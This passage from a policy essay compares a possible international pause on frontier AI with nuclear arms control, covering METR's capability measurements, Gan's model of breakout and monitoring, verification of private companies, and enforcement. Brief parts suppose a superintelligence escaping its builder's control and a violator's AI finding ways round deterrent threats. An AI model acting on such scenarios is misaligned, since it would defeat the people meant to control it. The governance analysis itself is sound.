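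Recent evidence shows that the starting point is moving fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task, mostly in software, that a model can complete half the time. In March 2025 that length was about an hour of a skilled person's work. Public models now manage up to 27 hours, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) objects that such tests overstate what models can do. At an 80 per cent success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times those that OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times Google's. This is a good reason not to take 27 hours as a measure of ordinary office work, but negotiators would still have to expect rapid change.

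A pause would slow this progress, but it isn't clear by how much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI already speeds up research at one leading developer. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own research work was probably responsible for most of the increase. The success of a treaty that caps chips but fails to stop research would depend heavily on whether AI could keep speeding up its own improvement with a fixed supply of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the new evidence rules out the strongest claims that a lack of chips would prevent this, but that a shortage could still slow progress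 later.

AI that can do research also weakens the hope that skills would fade, as the skill of making Fogbank did. Anyone with its weights and enough chips could still use it after human experts had retired. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before such systems exist, because a later treaty would have to control how people use finished models as well as how they train new ones. METR's findings suggest that controls on use are already becoming necessary.

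### How long a lead would last

Suppose Varland and its neighbour have both stopped developing AI, and Varland secretly resumes. The neighbour eventually notices, debates how to respond and resumes too. The neighbour's delay gives Varland a head start, as it would in a race to rebuild nuclear weapons, but the length of Varland's monopoly is much harder to estimate with AI.

Nobody knows how long Varland would need to build a system that gave it a decisive advantage, or whether it could build one at all. No inspectorate has had to find a secret training run under a treaty, so the neighbour's delay is also a guess. Analysts measure the gaps between today's models, but the neighbour could take longer than Raschka's 93 days to catch up. That figure is the lag behind companies that sell their systems to the public, which lets competitors study them, and a secret project would reveal much less.

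A few crude bombs that could survive an attack would be enough to end a nuclear monopoly. A second AI might not restore the balance in this way, because the first could be improving faster. In one model of rapid AI progress, described below, a developer takes 15 months to get halfway to its goal and only three more to finish. A rival following the same path three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished.

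The neighbour would still have other means of defence, however. A state that broke an AI treaty could face countries with thousands of nuclear weapons, whereas one that broke a nuclear ban would face countries with none. Brad Roberts asked how enforcers without nuclear weapons could confront a violator that had them, and this problem would not arise in the same form. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to use threats of this kind if necessary. They might prevent a conquest, but carrying them out would be dangerous, and the violator might hope that its AI would eventually find a way round them.

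In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, offers the closest AI equivalent to the earlier calculations of monopoly time. Gan imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower makes most of its progress by picking up the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to pick up, so it takes 12 months to draw level.

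Both countries then agree to pause but keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheated at the start would catch up in 12 months. If it waited two years before cheating, it would catch up in only 5.7 months because it would have far more chips. The visible gap between the two countries would be the same in both cases. The leader would have less time to respond, so monitoring would have to become more intensive. At some point, the burden of monitoring would outweigh the agreement's benefits to the two countries.

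| Rivals in Gan's model | Time to respond at the start | Time to respond after 24 months | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, learning mostly from the leader | 12 months | 5.7 months | month 18.9 |
| Follower six months behind, with equal computing power and its own research | 4.4 months | 1.2 months | cannot start |
| Equals, if a 12-month lead is decisive | 12 months | 3.9 months | month 12.4 |
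| Equals, if a six-month lead is decisive | 6 months | 1.7 months | cannot start |

Halving the cost of monitoring extends the main example to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents any agreement. Gan chose these inputs to illustrate the argument, so the dates are not forecasts. The direction of the effects is more informative. Closely matched rivals have less time to respond, which is discouraging if leading countries are only a few months apart. In this model, a treaty that also stopped both sides from adding chips would keep that time from shrinking further, unless methods improved.

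Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive, for example because the follower could use its temporary lead to hurt the other country. If winning instead meant reaching the most advanced system first, the follower's cheating would fail, because the leader's research is so much faster that it would still finish first even if it did nothing for the full three years of the planned pause. The most important unknown in the comparison is therefore whether a lead of a few months would be decisive, and neither nuclear history nor current tests of AI can settle it.

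### A weapon that might turn on its builder

A state that builds a superintelligence may not expect to control it, which gives it a reason for restraint that a state secretly building a nuclear bomb does not have. In the earlier game, a country scored 5 if it could rearm alone and dictate terms, and 4 if both countries abstained. Suppose any breakout now has a one in four chance of ending in a loss of control, which leaves everyone with 0. Breaking out alone then scores 3.75 on average. Varland does better by abstaining if it is at least 86 per cent sure that its neighbour will abstain too.

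For deep limits on AI to work, governments would have to believe in the danger, and even that may not be enough. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit in 1945 of three in a million for the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. By contrast, Scher and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 per cent. Anthropic still builds advanced systems. People who think a rival will take the risk anyway may see little benefit in holding back alone.

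The danger could also make cheating harder to deter. An agreement deters violations partly because the other side can threaten to resume its own development. Gan tried a version of the model in which an immediate race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower cheat than join the race, so no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of joint safety research has made a race less deadly, and the agreement can work only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Other punishments, such as sanctions or sabotage, would not have this weakness, since they don't require the leader to build anything dangerous.

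### When companies hold the secrets

Governments own the world's nuclear weapons, but private companies lead the development of AI. A treaty would bind these companies only through national laws, and their investors and customers would press them to look for exceptions. Their employees could also move to a country outside the agreement.

Commercial secrecy can obstruct AI inspections, much as military secrecy obstructs nuclear ones. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its assessment, but removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. An inspector from a rival country would presumably see less, just as foreign inspectors are not allowed to measure the plutonium in a warhead. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine a company's code and report only whether it broke the rules. This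 is still speculative, and each side would have to trust the inspector's software.

Private ownership has one advantage for verification. Large companies need outside suppliers, electricity contracts and staff who can leave, so they may find it harder to keep a big project secret than a military laboratory would. That advantage would shrink if a government took over the work.

### Lessons that carry over

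The nuclear record is most useful on enforcement. Given the disputes over how to punish Iran and North Korea, AI negotiators should settle who will punish a violator, and how, before anyone makes the deepest cuts. The draft treaty only partly does this. It provides for sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt a forbidden project. But the United States and China are the only initial members of its governing council, and both must agree to any decision. If either broke the treaty, it could block the council from acting, just as a permanent member can block the Security Council. The other would have to act alone, and the draft seems written with this in mind, since it supports each country's independent intelligence-gathering and provides for "protective actions".

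Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that parties could not physically stop one another and that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke mentions a stronger arrangement, in which each country holds a key to the others' AI equipment and can halt their work by withholding that key. This would come closer to an automatic penalty than anything available to nuclear inspectors, because nobody would have to vote or launch an attack. It would also let a hostile country halt a rival's work when the rival had done nothing wrong, so governments might resist it for the same reasons they would resist automatic sanctions.

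Negotiators should also compare warning time with response time, as with a nuclear breakout, and repeat the comparison as the pause continues. In Gan's main example, detecting a violation after ten months is soon enough at the start of a pause, when catching up takes 12 months. A year later, catching up takes 8.6 months, so the same inspectors would be too late. One or two months spent preparing to restart would shorten the agreement's life from 18.9 months to 14.8 or 10.9 months, respectively. A delay like the Security Council's 52 months over Iran would be far too long.

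The rules for leaving a treaty raise the same problem. Finke recommends four months' notice, one month more than the NPT requires, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. That would give the parties time to respond if a country outside the treaty suddenly started building, but much less protection against a party that already had a large data centre and could begin training on the day it left.

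States would also hedge by keeping their chips, factories and researchers, all of which they could describe as necessary for permitted services or safety work. Finke warns that developers who expected the limits to end on a fixed date could use the remaining time to prepare. Nuclear experience suggests judging such preparations by how much they shorten breakout time, because their purpose is so hard to prove. A cap on the total number of chips would be easier to check than a promise to use them only for peaceful work.

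### Objections to the analogy and to the limits

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and also lists critics' objections to the comparison. Critics point out that nuclear weapons have one purpose while AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, that private developers matter more in AI, and that experts disagree about the dangers. AI is also changing quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that such differences can make a comparison useful, since we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but the critics are right that resembling the IAEA does not strengthen a proposal if inspectors would have nothing as stable as plutonium to measure.

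In a work Hatz reviewed, Boudreaux and colleagues draw a political warning from the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected that plan because it seemed to preserve America's nuclear lead, and a rival may likewise reject an AI treaty that freezes the leader's advantage. To avoid this, the draft treaty would give China an equal place on the council, and Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead. That may make the treaty fairer to China but harder to win support for in Washington.

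Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt altogether. They argue that armed forces want the abilities that would trigger the halt, such as hacking, and that each side would keep working in secret because nobody could verify the other's promise. They also think treaties will not hold without a threat of force. The draft treaty's inspectors and provision for force address part of this criticism. Its only response to military demand is the hope that governments will come to fear superintelligence more than they want it. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough.

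Others oppose nearly all restrictions. Hendrycks and colleagues, who also criticise this camp, say its members fear that rules would slow American companies and let China win, and that chip controls would concentrate power. They add that the camp believes AI helps defenders more than attackers. Scher and colleagues reply that some threats, such as engineered diseases, may be much easier to create than to stop. They concede that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but think whoever controlled a superintelligence would have far more power to abuse.

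Opponents of limits on AI have another argument that supporters of nuclear deterrence lack. A country can dismantle its warheads and keep its nuclear power stations, but a country that stops developing more capable AI may also give up new medicines and faster economic growth. Finke compares this sacrifice to the one environmental treaties require. The prospect of these benefits would give every government an honest reason to want the limits relaxed, and other governments would find it hard to tell that reason from a wish to get ahead.
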